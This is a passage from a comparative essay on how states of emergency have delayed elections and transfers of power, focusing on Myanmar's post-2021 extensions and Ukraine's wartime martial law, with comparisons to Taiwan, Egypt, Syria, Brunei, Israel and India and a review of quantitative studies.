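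A commander who has not finished restoring order can ask for more time. While parliament's term is running, the president decides and must report the extension to parliament. Once the term has expired, the council decides under section 425 and may "normally permit two extensions" of six months each. When the commander reports that he has completed his duties, the council must cancel the transfer of power to him and hold an election within six months.

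The emergency therefore ends when the commander-in-chief reports that his work is done, and he loses his emergency powers by submitting that report. The council could refuse him an extension, but no court or parliament can declare his work done. Amending these sections requires the votes of more than 75 percent of parliament, so the army can block any change with its quarter of the seats. An amendment that passes parliament must then win the votes of more than half of all eligible voters in a referendum.

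### How the coup used them

In November 2020 the National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won 396 of the 476 parliamentary seats contested. The army's ally, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP), won 33, and the army alleged fraud. On the morning the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained Suu Kyi and the elected president, Win Myint. Vice-President Myint Swe, a retired general, became acting president, declared a state of emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

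On the day of the coup, the constitutional scholar Crouch (2021) pointed out in *Emergency Powers in Myanmar* that the power to declare an emergency belongs to the president. Myint Swe was acting president only because the army had detained the sitting president, and ConstitutionNet calls the declaration unconstitutional.

The army's legal case was also weak. It counted 11.3 million questionable votes and argued that the NLD had attempted an unlawful seizure of power by convening parliament without resolving them. Election monitors found no fraud that would have changed the outcome, according to a Reuters report in DVB's *Regime forms commission led by Min Aung Hlaing to hold elections*. Even if the army's count had been right, convening parliament is hard to describe as insurgency or violence.

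### Seven extensions

The army soon moved the election to August 2023. The constitution normally allowed one year of emergency rule, two extensions and then six months to organise the vote, so this was about the latest date possible. The army's first two extensions used up the number normally allowed.

The table's reasons for the later extensions come, in order, from ConstitutionNet (2023), JURIST's *Myanmar junta postpones promised August election*, Malay Mail's *Statement* (2024), Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar junta extends state of emergency by six months* and The Diplomat's *Myanmar's Military Junta Extends State of Emergency For Seventh Time*.

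| Extension began | Main reason given | What it meant for the election |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | The commander's duties were unfinished | Due by August 2023 |
| August 2022 | The commander's duties were unfinished | Due by August 2023 |
| February 2023 | Insecurity, and an unfinished review of voter rolls | August date in doubt |
| August 2023 | Fighting in Sagaing, Bago and Magway | August vote postponed |
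| February 2024 | Situation "not normal"; fighting "terrorists" | Delayed again |
| August 2024 | Voter lists and a census | Possibly in 2025 |
| February 2025 | "Stability and peace" | Later in 2025, no date |

The army added new reasons for delay more than it replaced old ones. It had complained about voter lists in 2021, and the lists were still unfinished in 2024, when it said it needed a census to compile them. Officials held the census late that year but completed it in only 145 of the country's 330 townships. They counted part of the population in another 127 and nobody in the other 58. After the census, the army cited stability as its reason for delay.

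In early 2023 Min Aung Hlaing had also said that voting must take place in at least half of all electoral districts, a condition outsiders could have checked. The final extension relied on "stability," which has no such threshold.

### Reading "normally"

On 31 January 2023 the council met to approve a third extension of the state of emergency, one more than section 425 normally allows. Myint Swe acknowledged the limit but said that circumstances were unusual and it was "suitable to extend it one more time". The council later extended the emergency four more times.

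The legal argument for extending the state of emergency rested on the word "normally". According to an official account in Eleven Media's *NDSC decides to extend country's State of Emergency by further six months* (2023), the word required the council to take exceptional situations into account. Myint Swe put the question to the Constitutional Tribunal, which agreed with this reading.

The wording gives this reading some support, since the drafters did not write "no more than two". But an emergency is by definition abnormal, so a limit with an exception for abnormal situations will rarely apply. The section also sets no second limit for exceptional cases. The political analyst Ye Tun made this point in Development Media Group's *Extension of emergency rule casts further doubt on election prospects* and added that the regime had appointed the tribunal. The veteran lawyer Gyi Myint told Than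 Lwin Times (2023) that the tribunal had no standing, because neither an elected president nor parliament had approved its members.

The council was not independent either. Five of the nine members who attended its January 2024 meeting were senior officers, including Min Aung Hlaing and his deputy, according to Asia News Network's *Myanmar's SAC extends state of emergency for another six months* (2024). Min Aung Hlaing argued for extending the state of emergency, and the other members agreed.

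Until July 2024, a separate acting president, Myint Swe, at least announced the result. He then went on medical leave, and Min Aung Hlaing took over his duties, including the power to extend the emergency, as DVB's *Regime extends nationwide state of emergency* reported. For the last two extensions, Min Aung Hlaing made the request as commander-in-chief and considered it as acting president.

### A danger that followed the coup

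Security forces crushed the protests that followed the coup. Activists then left the cities to form guerrilla groups and fought alongside ethnic minority armies, according to Myanmar News' *More than 100,000 killed in Myanmar since 2021 coup, monitor says*. By July 2026 a conflict monitor had counted 100,114 deaths on all sides. Min Aung Hlaing blamed these new militias and the rival government formed by deposed lawmakers when he justified the third extension.

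The army, by contrast, blames the NLD for the crisis. According to the account of its July 2025 council meeting published by Myanmar Digital News (2025), the NLD refused to deal with fraud, its supporters turned protests into violent attacks, and long-standing insurgents took advantage. The army says it declared 27 unilateral ceasefires from December 2018 onwards and that Min Aung Hlaing met ten ethnic armed organisations in person. It also says the country's armed conflicts "are not new occurrences".

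That last claim is true, since some of the ethnic armies had been fighting the state for decades. But the older wars had not prevented the 2020 election, which filled 315 of the 330 elected seats in the lower house. The 2025–26 election filled about 264. Much of the difference probably comes from the war that followed the coup, although some ethnic armies also used the military's weakness to take territory they had long wanted.

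The danger the army cited to justify the delay was real, though the army had done much to create it. Min Aung Hlaing admitted in February 2023 that more than a third of townships were not under the army's full control, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Junta extends state of emergency, delaying election*. A fair nationwide vote was impossible that year.

Extending the emergency did not remove the danger either. Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta announces fourth extension of emergency rule* reported that after the third extension the army imposed martial law in 40 townships and launched a brutal campaign, but the resistance grew stronger. A monitoring group counted at least 383 civilians killed in the five and a half months to mid-July 2023. This is better evidence than Despouy had for his claim that a long emergency can worsen the crisis behind it. Still, people were fighting military rule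 itself, so an election without the NLD in August 2023 would hardly have persuaded them to stop.

### Lifting the emergency in the middle of a war

On 31 July 2025 Min Aung Hlaing, as commander-in-chief, reported to the council that his government had resolved every issue that existed when the emergency began. RTHK's *Myanmar junta ends state of emergency* (2025) noted that an order he signed then returned power from the commander-in-chief to the head of state. He was also acting president, so he held both offices.

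For two and a half years, the military government had cited the fighting as a reason to delay the election. The fighting continued, but Min Aung Hlaing now argued that letting armed conflict prevent an election would stifle democracy, and that armed groups could press their demands in the new parliament. He planned to hold the vote in phases, citing the election of 1951–52, which an earlier government had held region by region because of insecurity. He could have cited the same precedent for holding an election in 2023.

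Taiwan's government also lifted martial law while saying that the threat remained, but it then let its opponents compete, whereas Myanmar's army had already removed its main competitor. In 2023 the election commission dissolved 40 parties, including the NLD, which had failed to re-register under a strict new law. Most of the NLD's leaders were under arrest. China was backing the election and pressing rebel groups near its border to stop their offensives. The NLD's removal and China's support probably explain the timing better than the army's claim to have finished its work.

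A State Security and Peace Commission replaced the army's ruling council. International IDEA (2025), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, called the new body "almost identical" to the old one. Min Aung Hlaing chaired it and remained acting president and commander-in-chief, but passed the post of prime minister to one of his advisers, General Nyo Saw.

The nationwide emergency was over, but the next day the government declared a new emergency, with martial law, in 63 townships. It had also passed a law against disrupting the election, with penalties up to death, so people who campaigned against the vote could still face severe punishment.

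### The election and the new government

The army held the election in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, which just met the constitution's six-month deadline. Official turnout was between 52 and 56 percent. Fighting prevented voting in 102 townships, where Min Aung Hlaing has promised special elections in 2027, according to the Associated Press report *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (The Pioneer, 2026). Opposition groups, including the lawmakers ousted in the coup, boycotted the vote.

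The USDP won 231 lower-house seats, up from 26 in 2020. Together with its ally the army, which appoints 110 members, it held more than three-quarters of the chamber. Min Aung Hlaing took office as president on 10 April 2026.

He gave up command of the army shortly before that. His successor, Ye Win Oo, had been joint secretary of the old ruling council, and the council's secretary, Aung Lin Dwe, is now speaker of parliament. All three men attended the meeting that extended the emergency for the last time, according to Asia News Network's *Nationwide state of emergency in Myanmar extended for six months* (2025).

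Thirteen days after the inauguration, the new government imposed martial law in 60 townships for 90 days. In July it asked parliament for another 90 days, according to Burma News International's *Martial Law Extension Will Not Alter Chin State Conflict, Say Resistance Leaders* (2026). The number of townships fell to 58 that month and to 55 in October, when the army said conditions in three townships had returned to normal. In the remaining 55, Ye Win Oo holds executive and judicial powers, and military tribunals can sentence civilians to death, according to DVB's *Myanmar military regime extends martial law in 55 townships* (2026). The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, controls 15 of those townships, so martial law there can have little effect on who governs.

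### Whether power changed hands

Min Aung Hlaing had promised to transfer power to whichever party won, and in a narrow sense he did. The emergency ended, the vote took place by its deadline and a parliament is sitting. Extensions of martial law now go to that parliament, unlike the seven extensions of the national emergency. His decision to leave the army may also matter in time, because he no longer commands the troops himself and Ye Win Oo could become a rival.

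A promised handover has to allow for somebody else taking over. The party that had beaten the army's allies in 2020 could not stand, and Suu Kyi was still in detention in October 2026, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Questionable governance* (2026). Power passed from a military council to a president and parliament drawn largely from the same group, which changed the form of government but is hard to call a handover.

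Very little changed when the army lifted the emergency in July 2025, which fits the view that an emergency is only a label. That view fits the preceding four and a half years less well. The army had its weapons throughout, but the emergency gave its commander the power to make laws, and the army used the delay to rewrite the party law, dissolve the NLD and choose when to hold a vote. The constitution's emergency sections remain in force, so if a president declares another nationwide emergency, power will go to Ye Win Oo.

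## Ukraine since 2022: elections postponed during an invasion

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and President Volodymyr Zelensky declared martial law the same day. Martial law is still in force in December 2026, and Ukrainians have not voted in a national election since 2019. Unlike Myanmar's army, which did much to create the danger it later cited as a reason for delay, Ukraine's government faces a danger that it did not create and that outsiders can verify.

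### A decree every 90 days

According to a notice from the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, the 2015 martial law statute covers armed aggression, the threat of an attack by another state, and dangers to the country's independence or territory. The president issues a decree, which parliament must approve, and parliament keeps working under martial law. The Centre of Policy and Legal Reform's *Parliament under conditions of war* (2024) explains that Ukrainian law does not let deputies delegate their lawmaking, whereas Myanmar's constitution gives all such power to the commander-in-chief.

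Martial law lapses unless the president and parliament both act to renew it. The first periods lasted 30 days, and since May 2022 each has lasted 90. On 26 October 2026 deputies extended it to 29 January 2027 with 293 votes (Центр журналистских расследований, *Рада продлила военное положение и мобилизацию еще на 90 дней*, 2026). This was the 21st renewal, and only one deputy voted against it (h.ua, *Рада продовжила воєнний стан і загальну мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*, 2026). Support has slipped since May 2023, when a renewal received 324 votes (Interfax-Ukraine, *Rada extends martial law, mobilization in Ukraine until Aug 18*), but the government needs only 226.

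### Two terms that ran out

The martial law statute bans presidential, parliamentary and local elections while martial law lasts. A parliamentary election was due in October 2023. The presidential election was due on 31 March 2024, and Zelensky's five-year term ended on 20 May, according to LB.ua.

The constitution explicitly extends parliament's term until a newly elected parliament meets after martial law, but it has no matching clause for the president. Zelensky's defenders rely on Article 108 of the Verkhovna Rada's *Constitution of Ukraine*, under which a president serves until the next one takes office. Before his term ended, Ukrainian politicians and lawyers debated whether to ask the Constitutional Court to settle the matter. In February 2025 parliament passed a resolution affirming his authority, according to a JURIST report that Dadparvar reposted. The resolution is useful evidence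 of political support but a weaker legal argument, because the deputies were also staying in office under martial law.

Parliament could allow a wartime presidential election by amending an ordinary statute, but it could not do the same for its own election, because the constitution protects its term and cannot be amended under martial law. In ConstitutionNet's *Head of Ukrainian civic organization argues holding legislative elections would violate constitution* (2026), Olha Aivazovska, head of the election watchdog OPORA, defends this protection as a safeguard against a leader who wants to dissolve parliament. The ban on amendments also prevents parliament from suspending the presidential term limit for Zelensky, the way Taiwan's National Assembly did for Chiang Kai-shek in 1960.

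Before 2022, Ukraine's parliament had already used a declaration of martial law to secure an election. In November 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, President Petro Poroshenko declared martial law in part of the country. His opponents feared he would use it to delay the coming presidential election. Parliament's newspaper published his decree and a resolution calling that election in the same special edition, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Law on introduction of martial law, resolution on presidential elections published*. Martial law lapsed after 30 days, and Poroshenko lost the election to Zelensky.

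### Who could not vote

The government's main argument is that a wartime election would shut out too many people. *About nine million abroad, millions under occupation, soldiers at the front* (Zoria, 2026) reports Zelensky's list of groups who could not vote. Some of these obstacles could justify a much longer delay than others.

Russian attacks are the most serious obstacle to holding an election. An election gathers people in known places on a known day, and air-raid alerts could close polling stations for hours. Ukraine voted in 2019 while fighting continued in the east, and soldiers cast ballots near the front line in Avdiivka. But the war was much smaller then, and most of the country was out of danger. Hundreds of thousands of Ukrainians now serve in the armed forces. Commanders would have to pull soldiers back to vote or let election officials bring ballot boxes to the front. A lasting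 ceasefire would ease both problems.

Many voters have left Ukraine. Schäffer (2026) reports in *Ukraine's next election* that 4.43 million people had temporary protection in the European Union in August 2026. Zelensky puts the number of Ukrainians in all countries abroad at about nine million. Embassies cannot handle that many people, so Schäffer, who directs a research institute in Vienna, wants Ukraine and its partners to start arranging polling stations, staff and money now. Zelensky has suggested a digital vote, which would need strong protection against Russian interference. Many of these people may never return, so their absence is a stronger reason to prepare for voting abroad than to delay the election.

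The millions of people under Russian occupation cannot realistically vote, and a ceasefire along the current front would not change that. If Ukraine waited until they could vote, its election could be delayed as long as Taiwan's was while the government there waited to recover the mainland. Zelensky has offered to hold a vote during a ceasefire, so he has not made their participation a condition. Ukraine already held its 2014 and 2019 elections without Crimea and the occupied parts of the east.

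Campaigning is difficult because martial law restricts movement and public gatherings. Some of these restrictions protect people from missiles, but the government could relax others. To that extent, it is circular to cite the difficulty of campaigning as a reason to delay the vote, because martial law itself creates that difficulty.

Officials also have a legal reason for caution. In RBC-Ukraine's *Why Ukraine cannot hold elections*, Dubovyk, the deputy head of the Central Election Commission, warns against lifting martial law just to hold a vote. Many laws and government decisions set deadlines such as three or six months after martial law ends, and mobilisation also depends on martial law. Brunei's emergency has become awkward to end for a similar reason, though Ukraine's laws became tied to emergency rule through fighting a war rather than through passing routine legislation by decree.

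### Who is calling for a vote

US President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that "the time has come" for a presidential election, according to ZMINA's *Majority of Ukrainians are against elections during the war* (2025). In October 2026 he suggested that Ukraine find a new leader "who could make a deal". Meduza's *Zelensky* (2026) notes that he also criticised Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. These complaints concern Zelensky's policy towards Russia, which Trump plainly hopes an election would change.

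Russia has an obvious interest in casting doubt on Zelensky's legitimacy, and its officials have questioned it since his five-year term ended. But Russia's attacks are the main obstacle to choosing a successor. In Austria, Herbert Kickl, leader of the far-right Freedom Party, has called Zelensky a "Machthaber", a ruler. Schäffer thinks a rushed vote would just give Moscow a new leadership to call illegitimate.

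Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky dismissed as defence minister in July 2026, made a better argument for voting. In a video on 18 August, he said Russia had in effect gained the right to decide when Ukrainians could choose their government. "Democracy cannot be held hostage by Russia", he said, according to Meduza's *Ukrainians marched for a month to get Mykhailo Fedorov his job back* (2026). He called for a legal and safe way to restore the democratic process during a long war, but did not say whether he meant a presidential or parliamentary election.

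Fedorov also had something to gain from calling for elections. The Jerusalem Post's *Ousted Ukraine defense minister Fedorov calls for wartime elections* cited a poll in which he comfortably beat Zelensky in a run-off. The same poll gave Zelensky a reason to prefer delay, so the two men's interests don't show who is right about holding elections during the war.

Fedorov's appeal found little support. Zelensky said a wartime election would be a "tsunami that would split Ukraine apart". Valery Zaluzhny, a former commander of the armed forces and a likely rival for the presidency, thinks it is premature to discuss voting until martial law ends. Euronews' *Ukrainian protesters reject Fedorov's call for wartime elections* (2026) reports that even the organisers of the protests demanding Fedorov's reinstatement rejected his call. Aivazovska agreed with Fedorov that Russia should not set the date,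 but said Russia had "hundreds of possible scenarios" for discrediting or stopping a vote that Ukraine had not prepared.

Fedorov's objection still applies. Even if Zelensky meets every legal requirement and sincerely wants an election, Russia can prevent one for years by refusing to stop fighting.

### What Ukrainians tell pollsters

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has repeatedly asked about elections. It interviewed 2,508 people in May 2024, 1,003 in March 2026 and 1,002 in September 2026. The table uses figures from Bukvy's *Majority of Ukrainians prefer post-war elections*, Ukrainska Pravda's *Only 10% of Ukrainians believe elections are possible before ceasefire* (2026), *69% of Ukrainians believe that elections should be held after war* and Texty.org.ua (2026).

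| Poll | Vote now or before the war ends | Vote after a ceasefire with security guarantees | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–25 May 2024 | 24% | – | 72%, until after the war |
| 26 November–29 December 2025 | 10% | 23% | 59%, until a final peace |
| 1–8 March 2026 | 12% | 13% | 69%, until a final peace |
| 12–21 September 2026 | 24% | – | 71% against elections now |

The apparent doubling of support for a wartime vote between March and September 2026 may be due to a change in the question, which offered a middle option in March but not in September. The two polls without that option, taken more than two years apart, gave almost identical results.

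The September survey covered only government-held territory, so it missed refugees and people under occupation. OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future*, a Polish study of Ukrainian opinion, notes that surveys also miss soldiers at the front and people living near it. It reports that in one KIIS survey, trust in Zelensky was 61 percent when respondents were asked for their own opinion and 53 percent when they were asked about an acquaintance's, so some people may be giving pollsters the answer they think is expected.

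Respondents don't seem especially afraid to criticise the government, however. In September, 44 percent said they felt disappointed in the authorities and 33 percent felt ashamed of them, while 53 percent thought Zelensky should serve only one term. In the December 2025 poll, only 28 percent of those who completely distrusted Zelensky wanted a vote before the war ended. These polls are far better evidence of consent to a delay than the absence of protest in Brunei, though a poll cannot replace an election for the minority who want one.

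### The offer of a ceasefire election

By early December 2026 nobody had set a date for a national election. *Ukraine without elections* (2026), a dekoder background article on wartime politics, appeared on 27 November, when martial law was due to last another two months.

In October Zelensky told the American broadcaster ABC that Ukraine would organise elections if Russia agreed to a total 60-day ceasefire. That month he also said he would stand in a wartime election, according to Ukrinform (2026). In November he said his government was planning for a vote after the war, but one could take place this winter if the United States persuaded Russia to accept a ceasefire, according to ForUA (2026).

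Foreign governments and journalists could check whether the condition of a 60-day ceasefire had been met, but 60 days is probably too short. According to Schäffer, who doubts that a fair vote is possible within Zelensky's timetable, the Central Election Commission wants to wait at least six months after martial law ends before opening an election. The offer may also be unpopular in Ukraine. Haftko (2025), in *Majority of Ukrainians oppose holding elections before end of war*, reported that 77 percent opposed voting during a temporary ceasefire without security guarantees. Zelensky may have made the offer mainly to show Trump that Russia was the obstacle, but he would find it hard to withdraw the offer if Russia accepted.

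### Checks that remain, and powers open to abuse

Outsiders can see the missiles, the front line and any ceasefire, so Ukraine's government cannot invent the danger or hide its end. They can also watch parliament vote every 90 days on whether to renew martial law. Opposition parties still hold seats, and deputies could refuse a renewal, but they have a reason to approve it because it keeps them in office too. Other institutions have kept some independence from the president. The day after Fedorov's video, The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s ousted defence minister calls for wartime elections* (2026) reported that anti-corruption agencies had announced an operation against presidential advisers.

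The government still has ways to weaken its rivals before an election. In February 2025 Zelensky cited threats to national security and imposed sanctions on Poroshenko, who leads an opposition party in parliament. The sanctions needed no court ruling. The power to impose them comes from a separate sanctions law, so it would remain after martial law ends.

Article 8 of *On the Legal Regime of Martial Law* (2015) allows the authorities to regulate the work of broadcasters and publishers. After the invasion, the main television channels began carrying a government-backed joint news programme, and in April 2022 three opposition-leaning channels lost their places on the national digital network. A shared programme made sense when Russian troops were outside Kyiv, but it would give the incumbent an advantage in an election campaign.

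Some wartime restrictions could also outlast the emergency. One bill would bar people associated with banned parties from public office. The *Joint Opinion on the Draft Law Amending Certain Legislative Acts* pointed out that, because Ukraine holds no elections under martial law, the restrictions would in practice apply only after martial law ended, when they should no longer be justified.

A ceasefire would test the government more severely than the war has. The statute allows martial law for a threatened attack as well as an actual one, and Russia could remain a threat for decades. Zelensky has also said the war will not be over until Ukraine has effective security guarantees, according to h.ua, and people can disagree about whether a guarantee is effective long after the fighting stops. If Ukraine kept renewing martial law through a lasting ceasefire, outsiders could no longer confirm the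 need for delay by looking at the front.

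## What the cases share and where they differ

Ukraine's parliament votes on martial law every 90 days, while Syria's never voted on its emergency in 48 years. The six governments also differed in what they had promised and in the dangers they cited.

| Case | Promise | Stated danger | Who judged it | Renewal period | Length | What ended it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | A constitution already in force | Communist rebellion | The president | None after 1950 | 43 years, 1948–1991 | The Assembly's repeal and a presidential declaration | Full elections; a National Security Act from 1987 |
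| Egypt | From 2005, to lift the emergency once a new law was ready | Terrorism, later also drugs | The president, with a compliant parliament | Two or three years | Over 30 years, 1981–2012 | Expiry, with a new parliament unwilling to renew | New emergencies from 2013; an anti-terrorism law in 2015 |
| Syria | Rights in the 1973 constitution | War with Israel | The government | None | 48 years, 1963–2011 | A presidential decree during an uprising | A counterterrorism law and court in 2012 |
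| Brunei | "Progressive steps" towards representation | The 1962 revolt | The Sultan | Two years | Almost 64 years so far | Very probably still in force | – |
| Myanmar | An election after a year | Alleged election fraud, then armed resistance | The commander-in-chief and a military-led council | Six months, after a first year | Four and a half years, 2021–2025 | The commander's report that his work was done | Local martial law; an election without the main opposition party |
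| Ukraine | Elections already due under the constitution | Russia's invasion | The president and parliament | 90 days | Nearly five years so far | Still in force | – |

Four of these emergencies have ended, all because the politics had changed rather than because the danger had passed. Taiwan's rulers lifted theirs to strengthen their claim to legitimacy, while the Communists still governed in Beijing. Assad lifted Syria's to calm an uprising, while the country was still at war with Israel. Egypt's lapsed after voters elected a parliament that would refuse to renew it, more than a decade after the insurgency had faded. Myanmar's army was still fighting when Min Aung Hlaing lifted the emergency there, but he had already got rid of the party most likely to beat him.

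In all six countries, the people who judged the danger also kept their posts or extra powers while it lasted. This is true even in Ukraine, where martial law extends deputies' terms. It does not prove bad faith, but it makes a government's finding that the danger persists weak evidence, so outsiders need another way to check.

The emergencies blocked a handover in different ways. In Taiwan, Myanmar and Ukraine, emergency law overrode an election, a term limit or an elected parliament. In Egypt, it mostly let the police lock up the opposition. Syria's constitution reserved the leading role for the Baath Party anyway, and Brunei's Sultan could leave the elected seats empty with or without an emergency.

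### Israel and India

Emergencies do not by themselves make governments put off elections. Israel has kept holding elections under a declared emergency that dates from 1948 and comes up for renewal every year. In December 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, extended the emergency by 29 votes to seven, with 82 of the 120 members absent, according to JNS's *Israel's state of emergency extended by a year*. It lets the government take measures that would otherwise be illegal, including detention without trial.

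Israel had a separate wartime emergency in the spring of 2026, when Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah were firing missiles at it. JNS's *Israel extends state of emergency beyond Passover* (2026) reported restrictions on work, schooling and outdoor gatherings of more than 50 people. Israelis still voted that October. According to ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026), Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats, down from a peak of 68 in the previous parliament, and turnout was the highest since 1999.

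Israel is a limited comparison because Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military orders and cannot vote for the Knesset. Its record shows only that a long emergency can coexist with competitive elections for citizens.

In India, declaring an emergency gave the government a legal way to postpone an election. In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and annulled her election to parliament. Thirteen days later, on her advice, the president declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". Police jailed opposition leaders and the government censored newspapers. During an emergency, the constitution let parliament extend the lower house's term by up to a year at a time through ordinary legislation. Gandhi's Congress party had enough votes to do this and did it twice, so an election due by March 1976 could have waited until March 1978.

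In January 1977 Indira Gandhi called an election for that March. Historians still argue about why, but she probably expected to win. Congress lost heavily, Gandhi lost her own seat, and her government lifted the emergency before handing over power.

India had already held a general election under an emergency, in February 1967. The government had declared that emergency in October 1962, during a war with China, and kept it in force until January 1968. The same party was in power in 1967 as in 1975, and the same rule allowed parliament's term to be extended, but in 1967 Congress could expect an election to keep it in office. By 1975 the prime minister faced a court judgment against her and a growing protest movement, so she had a motive to postpone the next election, and the emergency gave her a lawful way to do it.

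Israeli law makes it harder to postpone an election than Ukrainian law does. Under Israel's Basic Law on the Knesset (2008 text, hosted by WIPO), members can extend their own term only with 80 of 120 votes. Special circumstances must prevent an election, the extension may last no longer than those circumstances require, and the same law must set the new date. Netanyahu's bloc at its largest was 12 votes short, so it would have needed opposition support. In Ukraine, martial law automatically bans elections, so no separate vote on the delay is needed. How tightly a country's law ties elections to an emergency seems to matter more than whether the country has declared one.

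Gandhi left office after her defeat because the army had stayed out of politics and both the civil service and her own party accepted the count, not because of the rules. Myanmar's army, by contrast, rejected the count in 2020. After Gandhi's defeat, India's new parliament made it much harder to impose or extend an emergency lawfully. The 44th Amendment of 1978 replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency and required two-thirds of the members voting in each house to approve a declaration within a month and again every six months. It also restored the courts' power to review a declaration.

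An emergency is therefore not enough to delay a handover, and Brunei suggests it isn't necessary either, since the government there postponed the opening of the Legislative Council before the revolt that led to the emergency. But an emergency can make delay much easier for a ruler who already has a motive and the votes.

### Larger samples

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney tested the link between emergencies and democratic decline across sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The figure in their first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), was 59 percent.

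*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) compares 54 episodes of democratic decline with two lists of declared emergencies. The episodes come from V-Dem, a database built on ratings by more than 3,000 country experts. The analysis also accounts for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed in 86 percent of episodes.

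A 75 percent increase can still leave the risk low. If a democracy's chance of starting to decline in a given year were, hypothetically, 2 percent, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most democracies that declared one would not start to decline that year. The size of the effect also depends on choices about data and method, as the change between editions shows, although the direction stayed the same. Democratic decline covers far more than a missed handover. Hungary, for example, held its 2018 and 2022 elections on time, during a period that many experts count as one of steep decline.

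Taiwan, Egypt, Syria and Brunei were not democracies during their long emergencies, so this result doesn't cover them. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have also studied autocracies. Their paper *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) examines how quickly countries returned to their earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality after 850 emergencies. A fair share did so very rapidly. In some countries the return was very slow and may never have happened in practice. It took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

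In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year. They suppose that governments expect the measure to be unpopular. The finding counts against the idea that governments typically declare emergencies to avoid elections. However, it concerns new declarations, whereas most of the delay in the six cases came from emergencies that governments had declared years earlier and kept in force.

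Few governments seem to break their own constitutions when they declare an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven, and found that autocracies were more likely to make them. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more common among democracies. Neither result is much of a guide to how long emergencies last. Brunei's constitution lets the Sultan issue a new proclamation every two years indefinitely, so an emergency there can lawfully be permanent.

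*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, chosen because they had been firmly democratic for at least 15 years and had then declined substantially. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study, leaders in these countries used formal emergency powers, other powers that worked the same way, and a rhetoric of urgency. From 2015 Hungary's government relied on successive emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, often using the powers for unrelated purposes. In India, by contrast, the government has issued so many presidential orders since 2014 that the institute describes the result as undeclared rule by decree.

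India's recent record makes counts of formal emergencies harder to interpret. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) conclude in *State of Emergency* that emergencies and executive decrees can substitute for each other. A count of declared emergencies will miss a government that rules by decree without declaring one.

### What the numbers cannot settle

Democracies decline more often under a state of emergency, but the emergency may not be the cause. A leader who already means to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan. An insurgency or attempted coup may also both damage democracy and prompt an emergency. The first title of Lührmann and Rooney's paper likened emergencies to a fever, and in that edition they wrote that an emergency might be a symptom of a sick democracy and might also make it sicker.

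Measurement is another problem, because experts who rate civil liberties presumably lower a country's score when its government bans demonstrations under an emergency. Some of the recorded decline could therefore be part of the emergency itself rather than a separate effect of it.

Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether emergency declarations themselves do harm, because governments don't cause earthquakes. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, compared types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. So a declaration alone probably does little harm. But disaster emergencies may be harmless because of what governments do with them and how soon they end. A government dealing with a flood seldom needs to detain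 journalists, and it would have trouble using the flood to justify an emergency five years later. Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government. That finding fits India in 1967 and Israel now better than any theory about declarations does.

Terrorism is much harder to treat this way. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out in their book that attacks and unrest depend partly on what governments do. They found that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks, and took this as a reason to doubt that states of emergency work. The finding could equally mean that governments keep emergencies in force where they have good reason to expect another attack.

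The five countries the Israel Democracy Institute compared had all declined as democracies, so the comparison cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. To show that, it would also need stable democracies that declared emergencies and recovered, and the institute acknowledges that there are many of these.

The six emergencies in the table are an even less representative sample, because they were chosen for lasting decades or mattering a great deal. The four-day emergency in Wallis and Futuna is likely to be closer to the typical case, but nobody would write about it at length. We can learn from the six how a government uses an emergency to put off a handover, but not how likely that is to happen in the next country that declares one.

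### Cause or label

Of the six cases, Syria best fits the rival view that an emergency is only a label for power held by other means. The Baath ignored the existing emergency statute, never sought a renewal and had permanent laws against opposition. Its forces kept shooting protesters after Assad lifted the emergency.

In South Korea, by contrast, emergency rule collapsed overnight. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Crowds and parliamentary staff resisted and some of the security forces hesitated, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Yoon lacked the force to back his declaration, and he lost the presidency.

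Several rulers took care to give their actions a legal basis. Chiang Kai-shek relied on a court ruling about a quorum, Myanmar's generals sought a ruling on the word "normally", and Brunei's Sultan amended his constitution to validate old proclamations that no court was allowed to question. Mubarak's government called renewal votes in parliament without warning, although it had a safe majority.

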